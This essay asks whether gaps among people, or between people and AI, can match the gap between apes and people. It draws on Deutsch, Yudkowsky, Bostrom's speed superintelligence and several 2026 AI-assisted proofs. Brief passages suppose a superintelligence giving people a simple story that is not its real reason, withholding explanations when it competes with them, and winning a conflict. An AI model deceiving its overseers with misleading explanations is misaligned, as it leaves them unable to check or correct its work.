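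## Whether gaps among people, or between people and AI, can match the gap between apes and people

Chimpanzees and people differ in many ways, so whether another gap between minds matches theirs depends on what one measures. It could be as large in one respect and much smaller in the others. For example, a superintelligence might beat people in every contest and still be able to teach them every idea it has.

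### Five tests

The easiest measure of a gap is how many times as long the weaker side takes to learn the same thing. This ratio exists only if the weaker side eventually learns it, and no chimpanzee has ever learned to count without limit. A stricter test is whether there are tasks that one side cannot learn in a lifetime. It also matters whether teaching closes the gap, since people fail at many things only because nobody taught them properly.

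Someone who could never have found a result may still be able to follow and check it once somebody else has, whereas a chimpanzee can't follow or check a page of algebra. Another test of the gap is which side wins when the two want different things, and people who worry about superintelligence usually care more about this than about whether humans could follow its mathematics.

The table applies these tests to three pairs.

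| Test | Chimpanzee and child | Typical adult and leading mathematician | Human expert and 2026 AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of learning times | About 23 to 1 at picking the odd one out | Probably under 2 to 1 per attempt at school skills for most students; unknown for research | AI needs far more text, but fewer actions in some unfamiliar games |
| Tasks never managed in a lifetime | Chimpanzee: speaking in sentences, counting without limit | Adult: probably finding a proof like Perelman's | Expert: finding the Riemann proof. AI: nothing known for certain, though it still falls short at some office work |
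| Does teaching close the gap? | No | Largely, at school level; unknown for research | Within a day for the Jacobian counterexample; not yet for the Riemann proof |
| Can the weaker side follow and check? | No | Often, after years of study | Experts can check the Riemann proof with Lean but can't yet follow it |
| Who wins a conflict? | People | Neither reliably | AI at chess and Go; unknown more generally |

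Chimpanzees are the weaker side in every row, but they don't always fail completely. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a study in which animals and children could learn to open puzzle boxes by watching others. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions, but only the children, aged three or four, learned three-stage solutions.

Nobody has found a point like this between typical adults and mathematicians, though nobody has searched thoroughly. Mathematicians are clearly far ahead only at finding new results. Whether experts or AI systems are stronger depends on the task.

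The result of a conflict depends on much more than intelligence. An unarmed person would probably lose a fight with an adult chimpanzee, and people dominate chimpanzees because of weapons, farms and cities that took many generations to develop. One side can also win overwhelmingly without having a different kind of mind. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while his army of tens of thousands camped nearby. An AI that could defeat people just as easily might still have only thoughts that people could follow.

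### The adults and the deposit slip

Patel challenged Deutsch's theory of universal explainers by pointing to people at the low end of human ability. He said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans fall into the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey, and described them as unable to total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing or create the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, and suggested that the theory would fail if they couldn't. Deutsch and Richard Jozsa published the algorithm in 1992. It lets a quantum computer determine with a single query whether a hidden yes-or-no rule always gives the same answer or gives each answer for half of its inputs.

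Deutsch replied that a quarter of the population is far too many for hardware to be the cause. He accepts that some people have such severe brain damage that they can't do what an ape can. He thinks the others lack software, which includes ideas, culture and interests. He compared them to someone from a society where people think in terms of pride, manliness and fear instead of logic. That person would have to learn a good deal about our civilisation before learning about quantum computers, and English would be only a small part of what they had to learn. When Patel asked whether people with very poor literacy could learn about quantum computing if they made the right choices, Deutsch said yes.

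The survey supports Deutsch more than Patel's description of it suggests. Irwin Kirsch and colleagues reported in 1993 that many people in the lowest level could total an entry on a deposit slip. About a quarter of the people in that level were immigrants who may have been just learning English, and nearly two-thirds had not finished high school. Patel's question also combined learning with creating. Very few physicists could have created the algorithm in 1992, but physics students now learn it in a lecture or two.

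Patel then asked why people would choose badly paid jobs and low test scores if they could change their software. Deutsch answered that calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes the point in dispute. A society that required fluent Mandarin for most work would leave Brett Hall with the simplest jobs, and people there might wrongly attribute this to his brain.

Patel's best evidence came from identical twins raised in different families. Their IQ scores, he said, correlate at about 0.8, nearly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature of how adults treat children, perhaps between three and a half and four and a half years old, might determine IQ. Parents might unknowingly respond to a trait that twins share.

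This suggestion is weak by Deutsch's own standards. He wants explanations that are hard to alter without spoiling them, but an unknown treatment at an arbitrary age could explain almost any result. He didn't need the suggestion, because he also told Patel that software can be genetic and still be changeable.

The correlation between twins also doesn't show how large the differences between people are. A high correlation means that twins end up in similar places within the human range, however wide or narrow that range is. For example, identical twins are very similar in height, yet few adults are more than one and a half times as tall as other adults.

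### A human mind in an ape's brain

Deutsch's guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind has some support. A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person, and people can manage with much less working brain tissue than usual. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy, and some of these children go on to speak fluently and do well at school. This doesn't show that a chimpanzee's brain would be enough, because the remaining half is still wired like a human brain.

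If Deutsch is right, apes and people differ mainly in their programs. A machine that ran our kind of program on better hardware would then compare to us as we compare to a person with an ape's memory, who might think slowly and forget a lot but could still hold a conversation. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from speed and memory alone that the machine would be as far above us as we are above apes.

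But Deutsch's account includes two very different kinds of missing software. A teacher can supply what the adult with the deposit slip lacks, but giving a chimpanzee a human mind would, according to Deutsch, take intricate changes to its neurons, which no teacher can make. So teaching may not close a gap even if the gap is only in software. If an AI had a program that surpassed ours as ours surpasses the ape's, our brains might be able to run it after someone had rewired them, but until then we would be as far behind the AI as apes are behind us.

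Rewiring a brain would also change who was doing the understanding. Deutsch says that putting a human mind into an ape would create a person, and few people would say that the ape now understood quantum theory. If human brains needed the same kind of rewiring to grasp a superintelligence's ideas, it would be misleading to say that augmentation had let *us* grasp them.

Deutsch denies that any program could be as far above people as people are above apes. Patel questioned his all-or-nothing view of creativity with the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door. The cat seems to guess and then test its guess, as Popper thought scientists do. If a cat can have a limited form of creativity, perhaps ours is limited too.

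Deutsch thinks the cat is only running a sophisticated program from its genes. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest meets a pattern of trees it has never seen before, and its inherited program still lets it avoid them. Deutsch doesn't consider this creative, because another wolf would do the same in the same situation. But he counts telling a story about a wolf as creative, even though the story may be simpler than the chase.

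The wolf is a good example of inherited skill, but the abilities of apes that live with people are harder to explain as inherited. No ape's ancestors needed abstract symbols for "same" and "different", yet chimpanzees learned to use them and then did better at matching relations. Deutsch could say that an inherited learning program produced this too. If so, such a program can lead an animal to quite abstract new abilities without full creativity, and the step from ape to person looks less like a jump from nothing.

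### How far apart people are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks that all people are close together on any scale that includes other minds. In *My Childhood Role Model*, published on Read the Sequences, he contrasts two drawings of intelligence. One shows the range people meet in everyday life, from a village idiot to Einstein. The other shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that continues far to the right.

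Yudkowsky bases this on brain design. Einstein and the idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though Einstein may have had a few "engine tweaks". Both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee than from each other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence on Hofstadter's side. AI Impacts, a research group, compared people by their performance instead of their brains and concluded that the human range is wide relative to the space below it. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, about a third of entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. In chess, beginners have ratings of around 800 and world champions around 2,800. Under the formula behind the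 ratings, a player who is *d* points weaker than an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game. For a gap of 2,000 points, this is about one point in 100,000 games, though no one has tested the formula on such unequal players.

AI also took a long time to progress through the human range in some games. Chess programs needed about forty years to climb from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800, and Go programs needed about 25 years to cover most of the human range. If people's abilities were nearly equal on the scale of AI progress, programs would have passed them much faster. But the measured speed depends on the starting point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children who gave them a large head start to beating everyone, but only six months to get from never having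 won a professional game to beating the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky later conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the idiot's apparent level to Einstein's. He added that it had taken about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. His concession concerns the width of the human range, and he did not withdraw his claim that there is much room above it.

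Both sides may be right about what they measure, because similar brains can perform very differently. AI Impacts gives the example of runners, whose bodies have nearly the same design, though the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations could have this effect on brains. New ones arise in every generation, and breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, however hard the machine was to design. So a wide human range doesn't show how easily anyone could build a mind above it, and AI Impacts warns against inferring much from it.

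How wide the human range looks also depends on how hard the test is. A chimpanzee would score zero on the Putnam, as a third of the entrants do, but that only shows that the Putnam has no questions easy enough to separate them. On a test of carrying out simple spoken requests, nearly every adult would get full marks and tie with Einstein. The human range looks wide in chess and on the Putnam, which are hard enough to spread people out, and narrow in learning a first language, where nearly everyone succeeds. On the tests of teaching and lifelong failure, a typical adult seems much closer to Einstein than to a chimpanzee, but at finding new physics, the adult and the chimpanzee would both get almost nowhere.

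A single scale of intelligence works even less well for AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper that questions such scales, notes that they place narrow AI systems below us even though those systems beat us at particular tasks. The best systems of 2026 are far less narrow, but their abilities are still uneven. Williams considers whether AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still have trouble planning a wedding. Anyone who gives such a system a single position on the scale has to decide how much each ability should count.

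### Fifty years of thinking in 18 days

Deutsch grants machines an advantage in speed more readily than any other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated speed from other advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, even if it is no faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explains quality by comparing people with other animals. He also describes collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together.

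A mind 1,000 times as fast as a person's would do 50 years of human thinking in about 18 days. At a million times human speed, it would need 26 minutes. The guide mentions electronic components ten million times as fast as neurons, but a mind built from them wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast, since it might need many more steps per thought. Waiting for events in the outside world would also slow it down. For a mind 1,000 times as fast as ours, a one-week experiment would take the equivalent of 19 years.

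Suppose this mind could explain every step of its work, and a person could learn the results in a tenth of the time the thinking would have taken a human. That person could then learn those 18 days of work in five years. But in that time the machine would have done another 5,000 years' worth of human thinking, which would take 500 years to learn. A single student could keep up only if learning the results took no more than a thousandth of the time the thinking would have taken a human.

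A hundred students could keep up if they divided the work, because each year the machine would produce what would take one person 100 years to study. Together they would understand everything the machine had done, though each would understand no more than about a hundredth of it. Mathematicians are in a similar position today, since none of them can learn all of mathematics, and they don't conclude from this that other mathematicians are a higher form of life.

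Speed alone could therefore match or exceed the ape–human gap in some respects but not in others. A learning-time ratio of 1,000 is far greater than the chimpanzee's 23. In a conflict, the faster side could do in a day the thinking that would take the other almost three years. But a person could ask about any part of the machine's work and, given enough years, understand the answer, whereas a chimpanzee can't learn even a small part of quantum theory. A speed gap would keep individual people from understanding an idea only if the idea took more than a lifetime to learn and couldn't be divided among several people.

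The comparison also assumes that the explanations are honest. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does not correspond to the written one. The computer had therefore checked a different argument from the one people read. If a machine could give people a simple story that was not its real reason, they might feel they had followed its work when they had not.

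### The case that practical gaps can match it

The best argument that practical gaps can be as large as the ape–human gap starts with a person who can in principle understand anything (a universal explainer) but learns everything 23 times as slowly as other people. In 50 years, this person would learn what others learn in a little over two. Two-year-olds speak in short phrases, follow simple requests and know no mathematics. Kanzi the bonobo understood speech at roughly this level.

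An observer of this slow explainer might well conclude that it had a different kind of mind. More lessons would help, but so slowly that a researcher might not notice any improvement over a few years. If the slow explainer also forgot things, it might stop improving altogether. So even if human minds have no built-in limit and ape minds do, a difference in resources alone could produce a gap that looked, from outside, much like the one between apes and people.

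The same reasoning applies to minds that learn faster than ours. An AI that learned 23 times as fast as we do could learn in about two years what takes us 50. In 50 years it could learn what would take a person more than 1,000, and it could copy the results to other machines. People could learn any small part of what it knew, but some of its ideas might depend on so many earlier ones that no one could learn them all in a lifetime.

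Working memory limits could add to the gap if some important relation has too many variables for a person to hold in mind at once and nobody can find a way to split it into smaller parts. This is the closest a practical gap comes to Bostrom's quality superintelligence. A critic of Deutsch needs to claim only that people would never understand such a relation in practice, even if they could in principle.

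This argument depends on several numbers that nobody knows. The ratio of 23 comes from one task, and a chimpanzee's failure to count doesn't look like slow progress towards counting. Researchers haven't shown that any important idea needs 1,000 years of preparation or can't be split up. But Deutsch can't reject the argument by appealing to universality, because the slow explainer is universal too.

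### The case that language and teaching keep them smaller

The best counterargument is that people can tell one another what they have learned, while apes can do so only to a very limited degree. Young children learned the oddity rule much faster with instruction, so a ratio of trial-and-error learning times may poorly predict how fast the slower mind learns when the faster one teaches it.

If this is right, the ape–human gap is unusual because it separates minds that can use language without limit from minds that can't. A superintelligence would be on our side of that gap, and it might be a far better teacher than any person because it could find out exactly what a student had misunderstood and try many different explanations.

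The AI proofs of 2026 provide some evidence. Experts have already worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine reports that it combined well-known ideas in a way nobody had noticed, without introducing new concepts. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three AI-assisted proofs announced on the same day, ordered by how well people had digested them. People can read the proof about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids. They can see the general strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof, though it still needs proper writing up. Only the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed purely as computer code.

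AI helped produce all three, so AI involvement alone doesn't determine whether people can read a proof. Readability also depends on how much work went into writing each one up for human readers. The Riemann proof may also be inherently harder because it draws on so much number theory.

The Riemann proof is also shorter than its author first said. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted three days after the announcement that his figure of 250,000 pages was a joke. The written version has about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expects most of them to be unnecessary. At an hour a page, reading it would take 30 years instead of 125. That fits into a working life, although a reader would first need years of training.

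Others began to explain the proof almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides it into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. The argument first shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a fixed bound across long stretches of numbers. A counterexample on one side of a central line would make the sums exceed that bound somewhere, so there can be none on that side. A known symmetry then rules out counterexamples on the other side. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound.

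Rubinstein (2026) wrote a longer guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the main bound and reduces that bound to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, but doesn't fully prove any of them. A reader can therefore learn how the parts fit together but has to trust the Lean code for the hardest ones.

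No one has taught a chimpanzee this much of any piece of mathematics. But an outline is much easier to teach than a proof, and a person can repeat the three steps above without being able to defend any of them. If mathematicians are teaching the whole proof in graduate courses in ten years, that will be strong evidence that people can learn it. If the proof still takes tens of thousands of pages after decades of effort by people and AI systems, the case for a gap like the one between apes and people will be stronger.

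People can also check work they can't follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and several independent programs checked the result. Two of these programs come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. Chimpanzees have no comparable way to check what people tell them. But programs like these can't determine whether a business plan is wise or an adviser is hiding something.

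Teaching also requires a willing teacher. A superintelligence that wanted people to understand it could slow down, choose good examples and answer questions. One that was competing with people would have strong reasons not to, and they would have to work out its ideas from its actions. Our ability to learn from a patient teacher would therefore help us much less in a conflict. Apes face the same problem whenever people act against their interests.
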